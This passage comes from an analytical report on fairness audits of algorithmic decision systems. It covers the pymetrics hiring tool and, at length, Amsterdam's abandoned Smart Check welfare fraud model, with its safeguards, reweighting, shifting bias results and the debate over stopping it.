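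Then someone qualified would have to check whether the score predicts good work, and whether another model could predict it as well with a smaller gap. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court objected both to whom the tests excluded and to the lack of evidence that they predicted job performance, so an audit that measures only exclusion would miss the second problem. Finally, a failed audit would need a consequence, such as withdrawing the model until the company has repaired it, and a public record of how long the repair took.

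Companies would have less reason to volunteer for a stricter audit. The researchers worry that even their own findings will discourage vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. Companies volunteer only for audits they are willing to risk failing, which is a good argument for making stricter ones compulsory.

### What an audit of one tool cannot show

Even an excellent audit of the software for a single job would not reveal whether the same people are rejected by every employer. Suppose the same 100 people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If all ten employers use the same score, they all reject the same 50 people. If they decide independently, each applicant has about a one in a thousand chance of being rejected by all ten, so probably nobody would be. In both cases, each employer's audit would show a selection rate of 50%, and the impact ratios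 could all be 1.

To see the difference, someone has to track the same applicants across employers. Regulators can't do this with the yearly workforce reports from large American employers, because the reports don't identify individuals. A vendor can track applicants across its own clients, but not to employers that use its competitors. Discrimination law might not help applicants who do poorly at online games either, since they aren't a protected group.

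The records also stop at the recommendation, so they don't show whom employers interviewed or hired, or whether human recruiters would have treated Black and Asian applicants better or worse. The 40,833 extra recommendations would not have meant 40,833 extra jobs, because the number of vacancies would have stayed the same.

The researchers want legislators to consider requiring hiring vendors to give independent researchers access to their data, as European law already requires of the largest online platforms. The researchers' own agreement with pymetrics gave them access only until the end of 2025.

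## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Researchers could examine pymetrics only because the company let them, and governments are often no more open. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare algorithms in several European countries, had fought for over a year to get similar records in other investigations. In January 2023 it asked Amsterdam for the code and documents behind Smart Check, the city's system for checking welfare applications, and the city handed them over immediately. Officials were proud of the system. They had hired consultants, tested it for bias and asked welfare recipients what they thought of it. Later that year they tried it on real applicants, found that they couldn't rule out discrimination, and stopped using it.

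Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) attributed the scandal partly to a discriminatory algorithm used to detect possible fraud. In 2018, Rotterdam began scoring welfare recipients with a model from the consultancy Accenture that used 315 variables. These included household composition and enrolment in language courses (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, 2025). When Lighthouse tested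 the model, a non-Dutch mother who was short of money had one of the riskiest profiles. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often.

### What a flag meant for an applicant

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the investigations department if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. Her first payment may be late even if she only needs to correct a form. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser who used to investigate fraud.

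Smart Check was meant to decide, instead of a caseworker, which applications to send on for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine. This type of algorithm works out how much each fact about an applicant should raise or lower the score and adds these up, so staff can see where a score came from. The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

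When the model flagged an application, one enforcement officer first checked whether it needed investigating, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. If it did, a second officer investigated, and someone from another department made the final decision. The city trained staff not to trust the model too much, and caseworkers could still refer applications it hadn't flagged.

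Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The label was also partly subjective, as the city admitted. If staff had applied it more readily to migrants, the model could learn the same bias.

### The safeguards

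The city used nearly every kind of safeguard that responsible AI guidelines recommend:

- **Impact assessments.** It completed a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment and a human rights assessment known by its Dutch initials, IAMA.
- **Outside review.** It consulted Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, as well as its own data protection officer. All three approved.
- **Bias tests.** It compared the model's mistakes across groups and, unusually, did the same for its caseworkers.
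- **Reweighting.** When a test showed bias, it adjusted the training data and tested again.
- **Consultation.** It presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates.
- **Publication.** It put Smart Check in the Algorithm Register in spring 2023.

The IAMA comes closest to including the questions that critics say toolkits lack. Utrecht University wrote it in 2021 for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, whose English version is *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022). It has four parts: why an organisation wants an algorithm, what data and method it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. In the first part, the team is meant to identify the problem the algorithm is supposed to solve, answer "Why does it require an algorithm?"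 and discuss whether a process without one would do. In the last part, the team assesses how seriously the algorithm would interfere with people's rights and whether that is justified. If it isn't, the team should look for safeguards or alternatives and go through the questions again.

These are good questions, but mostly the people who want the project answer them. A project leader, a legal adviser and a subject expert take part throughout. For the questions about purpose, the form suggests "possibly" including a citizen panel or an interest group.

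There is no public sign that the IAMA changed Smart Check. The register links to the city's data protection assessment but only gives the name of the human rights one, so outsiders can't see what the team wrote. The IAMA came too late to influence the original decision to develop Smart Check, because the city began designing it in 2019, two years before the IAMA existed. It may have prompted changes later, but the design changes on record came from the Participation Council, whose complaints led the team to use fewer variables and drop age.

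Other Dutch organisations have found the IAMA useful for discussion. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), in *FRAIA in action*, report on 15 guided trials, which didn't include Amsterdam. Even sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised, but organisations didn't always know when an answer was good enough, and there was concern that people would treat the form as a formality. The trials probably give a favourable picture, because the participants had volunteered and Muis helped write the IAMA.

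The register has weaknesses too. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that Dutch government auditors examined 37 entries from ten national organisations and found that two-thirds left the field for impact assessments empty. The field for weighing advantages against disadvantages listed almost only advantages. Amsterdam's entry was not in that sample and does name its assessments, but it also lists almost only advantages. It still describes Smart Check as treating groups more equally than the old process and judging applications better than staff do. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the project because it couldn't rule out discrimination.

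### Choosing whom to protect from wrong flags

The city's main test of fairness was what Lighthouse calls the false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Officials chose it because unnecessary investigations harm people, and they wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model show that the choice of test mattered a great deal.

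| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not need investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

On the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among people whose applications were in order, it was 70% more likely to do so. The gap is smaller on the city's measure because that measure covers all applicants, and in these data about 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. That left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would have passed the city's test but still flagged 37% of the non-Dutch applicants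 who had done nothing wrong, compared with 28% of such Dutch applicants. On the measure in the last row, non-Dutch applicants fare better than Dutch ones, which is the same kind of conflict between measures that divided ProPublica and Northpointe.

### How the bias changed direction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse judged that, overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

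The team then reweighted the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Imagine that the data contain 100 people of each kind of nationality, and that investigators considered 40 of the Western nationals and 60 of the others worth investigating. Weights like these would remove the difference:

| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western nationals | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 ≈ 50 |
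| Non-Western nationals | 60 × 0.83 ≈ 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

The model now learns from data in which half of each group was worth investigating, so it is less likely to treat anything associated with nationality as a warning sign. Amsterdam's adjustment worked in the same direction. Reweighting corrects the original difference if it arose because staff were harsher with migrants. But if migrants really did make more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting trains the model to ignore some of those mistakes. The team may have had no way of knowing which explanation was true.

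In the city's tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals, and it appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained. The model also became worse for full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, and the city hadn't checked its results for parents.

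In spring and summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals 30% more often, and non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
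| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost equal for Western and non-Western nationals | Gap remained |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at picking out applications with real problems. Lighthouse thinks the 0.56 cut-off was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

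### How far to trust the pilot's figures

The city's own account is more favorable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the evaluation could not determine whether the model discriminated.

On performance, Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published its data and code. European privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The officials sent back totals for eight comparisons, such as men with women and parents with non-parents. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of working government systems are rare, so even this limited access is valuable. But Lighthouse had to trust the officials'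 totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The comparison with caseworkers is also indirect. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, but according to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications.

The city called the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive", which seems fair, because the pilot raised a suspicion of bias against women but was probably too small to confirm it. Suppose it had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women. Women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many men and women, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

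All these figures, including those for caseworkers, depend on investigators' judgment, because a flag counted as wrong if an investigator decided that the application hadn't needed investigating. If investigators were more lenient towards Dutch applicants, they would clear more of them, and more Dutch applicants would count as wrongly flagged. The caseworkers' apparent bias against Dutch nationals could therefore be partly due to investigators' leniency towards them. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the city's tests could not have detected it.

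### Objections that reweighting could not answer

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw Smart Check as a more efficient and less biased version of what the city was already doing. Unlike a caseworker's hunch, each flag came with reasons, and the city could test and adjust the model. Bodaar hoped it would spare honest applicants an investigation. On this view, the model should be compared with the caseworkers, and after reweighting it seemed fairer than they were.

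The city presented its plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, and after two more meetings the council advised it in March 2022 to stop. The team acted on the council's complaints about the design, such as the use of year of birth. But changing the weights in the training data could not address two other objections. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that using everyone's personal data to find so few was disproportionate. It also objected that the public had no control over such systems.

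Officials had a reasonable answer on proportionality. Caseworkers already read every application, and the model looked for serious errors of all kinds as well as fraud. The city promised that the model would lead to fewer investigations, which might have meant less intrusion for applicants overall, but it led to more investigations in the pilot.

De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" among its members about the benefits system. Some evidence suggests that their distrust was typical of people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower human decision on benefits and a faster AI decision with more wrongful refusals. Benefit recipients were more reluctant to accept AI than other people were. People not on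 benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The surveys weren't about Dutch fraud checks, but they suggest that officials may misjudge what applicants would accept.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to both the method and the purpose. He warned that correcting for nationality wouldn't guarantee fair treatment for smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that bias in those groups would be hard to detect. The totals the city gave Lighthouse don't combine sex with nationality, so they can't be used to check this. But his main objection was that the city shouldn't use data about people's past to judge what they will do. He said the city had used every tool in the responsible AI kit on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he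 advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. Green similarly recommends considering whether a prediction could be used to help people instead of policing them. Amnesty International goes further than de Zwart did in his advice to Amsterdam. It wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and sees strikingly little evidence that such systems work (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit takes a middle position, accepting profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

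Elected councillors had little say in the project until late. They learned about it in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

### Whether the process failed

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. De Koning and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. In April 2024, the city council backed his decision. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

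The safeguards failed to produce a model that worked fairly or well, even though the city had money, time, expert advice and political support. The three bodies that approved the model didn't prevent this, and the welfare recipients who opposed it were right to worry. The case is strong evidence that a team can't make just any system fair by carefully following the recommended steps. It is weaker evidence that nobody could have built a fair model, because the cut-off was badly chosen, the training data were unlike ordinary applications, and the team corrected for only one kind of bias.

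The other view is that safeguards exist to stop bad systems, and Amsterdam's did. The city ran several bias tests, limited the live trial to a few months and gave up a project its staff wanted to continue. Rotterdam never ran a bias test, and journalists had to expose what its model was doing. Some Amsterdam applicants presumably went through needless investigations during the pilot, but the city spared many thousands more that risk. The case reaches the third rung on the ladder of effects because a deployed system went out of use.

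This second view is right about the bias tests but overstates how much the process as a whole contributed. The city stopped because it had measured results on real applicants, had made avoiding discrimination a condition of going ahead, and had an elected politician who would take the blame. Other organisations improved their results under similar conditions. The childcare benefits scandal had also made discrimination by algorithm politically dangerous, and Groot Wassink acknowledged that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased model. De Zwart's advice arrived in the same month as the decision. Nobody can say how much each of these factors mattered, and there is no recorded evidence that the human rights assessment influenced the decision.

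If the pilot had shown equal error rates and fewer investigations, the city would probably have kept using Smart Check, though the objections to judging welfare applicants in this way would have been just as strong. When the reweighted model passed its tests in 2022 or early 2023, the city went ahead even though the Participation Council had told it to stop. The process could stop a model for failing a test, but not because the people affected opposed its purpose, however many of them did.

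If the city had followed the council's advice in March 2022, it would have avoided the pilot and some of the cost. The pilot did give other cities useful evidence that a model which looked fair on old applications could look unfair on new ones. But the city could have learned this without letting flags have consequences for applicants, by having investigators recheck new applications in the same harmless way they had rechecked the old ones.

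### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process that its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Groot Wassink had stopped the model because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city didn't hold its caseworkers to that standard, which none of them could have met either. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

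Anke van der Vliet, who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said the Participation Council's members had always considered the existing system discriminatory. They wanted the city to deal with benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living, constant demands for documents, and officials who distrusted them. Some of that is beyond the city's control, because national law obliges Dutch municipalities to punish people who break the rules. The city abolished the council at the start of 2024, for reasons that don't appear to involve Smart Check. In 2025 it set up a new advisory body that includes welfare clients (Gemeente Amsterdam (2025)).

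Human enforcement can be at least as unfair as a model. Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft* reports that the UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, shelved an internal study which found that people with bicultural surnames accounted for 44% of the files in one region but 74% of the fines.

Years of work on Smart Check never established which applicants caseworkers wrongly send to investigators and whose mistakes they let pass. Amsterdam could find out without building another algorithm. It could take a random sample of applications, including ones nobody had flagged, remove the names and nationalities, and have two investigators judge each one separately. If the investigators often disagreed, "investigation-worthy" would be too vague a label to train a model or a new employee on. If they agreed, the city could compare their verdicts with what caseworkers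 had done when they could see the names.
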